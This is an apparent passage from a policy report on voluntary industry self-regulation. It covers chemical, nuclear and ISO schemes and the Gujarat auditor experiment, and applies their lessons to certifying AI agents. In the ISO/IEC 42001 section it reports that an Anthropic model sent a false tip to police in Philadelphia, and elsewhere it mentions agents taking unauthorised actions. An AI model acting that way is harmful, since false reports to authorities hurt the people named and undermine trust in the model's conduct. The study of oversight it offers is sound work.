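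The industry later tightened the scheme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the codes with a modernised management system and added a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the scheme.

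King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and called the commission its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

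### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

ISO 14001 requires a facility to review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but it doesn't set pollution limits. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, it normally involves an outside auditor, who returns every year.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined whether certified facilities obeyed the law more often. Their sample contained 3,709 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. They first estimated each facility's chance of becoming certified from its size, emissions, inspections, past compliance and surroundings. They then estimated how certification affected the time a facility spent breaking air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001, correcting for the factors that had led it to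 become certified.

Certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical correction. In the uncorrected averages that Potoski and Prakash report, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The margin of error around the corrected estimate is also wide, from roughly four days to more than 50.

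The correction depends partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, rather than how much a facility may emit. They also got similar results from several other statistical models.

Facilities that had broken the rules about half the time were the most likely to join the voluntary standard, and nearly twice as likely as those that had always or never complied. Facilities that the government inspected more often were also more likely to join, so law enforcement was already pushing companies towards the standard.

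In a separate study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that those certified to ISO 14001 also cut their pollution more than others, again controlling for each facility's history and its decision to join. ISO 14001 has weak monitoring and penalties, so their results suggest that a scheme can have some effect without strong sanctions. Managers and regulators said in interviews that the outside audit discouraged companies from wilfully neglecting the standard. But Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if environmental laws were weaker.

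ISO 9001, a quality management standard, is a less demanding test because following it can benefit the company directly. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each company's chance of adopting ISO 9001 in a given year, known as a propensity score, and paired adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings (Levine and Toffel, 2008). Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

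Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. Two companies with identical accounts could still differ if one has an ambitious new manager, who might both adopt ISO 9001 and win more customers. Even if the standard caused all the growth, we could not infer much from the result about AI agents that harm outsiders. A supplier keeps its customers by delivering fewer faulty parts, but a landlord may gain nothing when its agent stops wrongly rejecting tenants.

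### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit cost about 40,000, so many probably skipped some of the tests.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another system. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes their experiment on 473 factories, 233 of which they randomly assigned to the new arrangement:

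| | Existing system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Payment | Negotiated with the factory | 45,000 rupees from a common pool |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineers repeated 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Incentive payments in the second year |

Random assignment largely solves the selection problem, because factories could not choose their group. The researchers also had independent engineers repeat measurements in both groups, using the same equipment and procedures as the auditors.

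Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the air), when 59% actually did. They reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of factories, but only 19% had such readings. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

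Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction. J-PAL attributes this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

These numbers suggest how large a penalty has to be when auditors are unreliable. A company that cares only about money complies if:

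chance of being reported × penalty > saving from breaking the rule

If every violation the auditors reported was genuine, a factory that broke the particulate limit had a chance of 7 ÷ 59, or about 12%, of appearing in the reports as a violator. A bank that faced the same odds and saved $30,000 a month by dismissing its clerks would need to expect a penalty of more than:

$30,000 ÷ (7 ÷ 59) ≈ $253,000 for each month without them

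With an auditor who always reported the truth, any penalty above $30,000 would do.

An AI developer that chooses and pays its certifier has the same power over it that factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. The certifier could be even more tempted to save on testing. At the prices in AISI's cybersecurity test, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, so a certifier that offered a certificate for $2 million could hardly have carried them out. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let developers shop among private certifiers in much this way.

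Under a better scheme, developers would pay into a common fund, certifiers would be assigned at random, and a second laboratory would repeat one test in five. The scheme could also look for suspicious clusters of results just within the limit. If a standard allows five errors in 1,000 orders and most certifiers report four or five, their records should be checked.

Copying the Gujarat system would not be straightforward. Only a few organisations can test the most capable agents, so a certifier would repeatedly assess the same developers even if assigned to them at random. The engineers in Gujarat could also repeat a measurement by an agreed procedure, but most tests of agents do not yet have one, and writing it is a job for a standards body.

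The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test voluntary compliance, because Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, and almost 10% of them had their water or electricity cut off for a time in the previous year as a penalty. Honest auditors would have had less influence over a factory that could leave the scheme.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

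ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, came out in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and selects controls from an annex, giving reasons for any it leaves out. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. It returns for a shorter audit each year and a full one every three years.

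If the furniture maker with the purchasing agent applied for a certificate, an auditor might ask to see the agent's risk assessment and the name of the responsible manager. She would check that the company followed its own procedure for approving changes, but she wouldn't test the agent on 1,000 orders to count its errors. The company would also set its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one required approval for purchases above $2,000 and the other let its agent spend $200,000 without it.

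*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company has a process for deciding these things, but a buyer has to ask the company what it decided for a particular agent. The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme examines a system's ethical qualities more directly, but it doesn't show what the company decided either.

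Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. One of its models later sent the false tip to the police in Philadelphia. A well-managed company can still build an agent that misbehaves, so the tip doesn't mean the certifier made a mistake. For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence about an agent's conduct.

Research on ISO 14001 gives some reason to think that a management standard can improve conduct indirectly. However, the facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied already had to obey detailed air pollution laws, and a management system helped them do so. Few laws specify what an AI agent may do alone, so there may be no external requirement that a management system could help a company meet.

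Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, and one would be difficult to do. King and Lenox noted that they were studying one of the most closely measured industries, in a country with extensive public reporting, and that similar research would be almost impossible in many others. Researchers have no public register of agents' unauthorised actions that would let them compare certified developers with uncertified ones.

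### What AI companies promised and disclosed

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour and to protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

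Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company scored zero if it published no evidence of keeping the promise, even if it had kept the promise. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, but the public cannot tell a discreet company from a negligent one. King and Lenox feared the same "smoke screen" in the chemical industry. Wang and colleagues also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, because they had no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed.

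Developers disclose even less about agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. They may have evaluated the underlying model, but that does not show what happens when the model has a browser and a payment card.

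Anthropic's policy on pausing shows how a company can loosen a voluntary commitment when keeping it would slow development. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, the company committed to pausing development of more dangerous models if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

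Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on, and could let them set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The argument is reasonable, but almost any company could use it to justify abandoning almost any costly commitment, since it usually has a competitor that has not made the same one. A standard from ISO or the IEEE would be a little more stable than a company's own policy because one company could not rewrite it, but the company could still stop following it.

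In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of its work. Anthropic also committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, without waiting for others to do so. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, but it could provide the informed outsiders whom the chemical industry's scheme lacked, if the evaluators can publish what they find.

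Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

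Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The practices that NIST and two security agencies published later in October are also voluntary. The external auditor is the most promising part of the accord. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits will have the same flaw as those in Gujarat before the experiment.

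### Which conditions hold for agents

The schemes with measured results differed in who checked the members and what happened to those that failed:

| Scheme | Outside check | Consequence of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | None required | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| ISO 14001 | Usually a yearly audit | Weak, but air pollution laws applied | Better compliance and lower emissions |
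| Nuclear power institute | Inspection by the industry | Referral to a regulator that could close a plant | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgment |
| Gujarat, existing audits | Auditor chosen by the factory | Fines or closure, if the auditor told the truth | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new audits | Randomly assigned auditor | Fines or closure | More accurate reports and less pollution |

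These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of any one condition, but in all three successes someone other than the company did the checking and a public authority could punish the company. Gujarat's existing system had both features and failed because the auditor depended on the factory. King argues similarly, in an essay for the Tuck School of Business, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

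Outside groups have audited some agents, but developers mostly set the terms. AISI, NIST's testing centre and METR have examined several leading models, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index had no published third-party test.

Sanctions for breaking voluntary standards are weak. A certifier can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a company that breaks the White House accord may suffer some embarrassment, but neither would stop an agent from running. A trade association that tried to punish members more severely could run into competition law, which King and Lenox give as one reason for the chemical industry's lenient enforcement.

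Buyers probably put the most pressure on organisations to follow voluntary standards at present. Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, and a large bank could refuse any agent that lacked spending limits or independent records. Many agent developers already hold the security certificates that corporate customers ask for. But buyers mainly protect their own interests. An employer has little reason to pay extra for a recruitment agent that treats rejected applicants more fairly, and an individual who subscribes to an agent has no bargaining power.

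The threat of law varies by place and by task. It is credible for high-risk systems in the EU, where the delayed duties now have fixed dates, and for banks and hospitals that already answer to a regulator. Several American states have considered bills on independent assessment. The threat is weak at the US federal level, since Trump vowed, on the day he signed the accord, never to "stifle" AI.

Companies are likely to follow the parts of an agent standard that protect them and their customers, such as spending limits, logs and a stop button. A rule that makes an agent wait for approval is, in Cihon's terms, an enforced standard. If the rule protects people outside the contract between company and customer, someone with legal authority would have to require compliance and choose the auditor.
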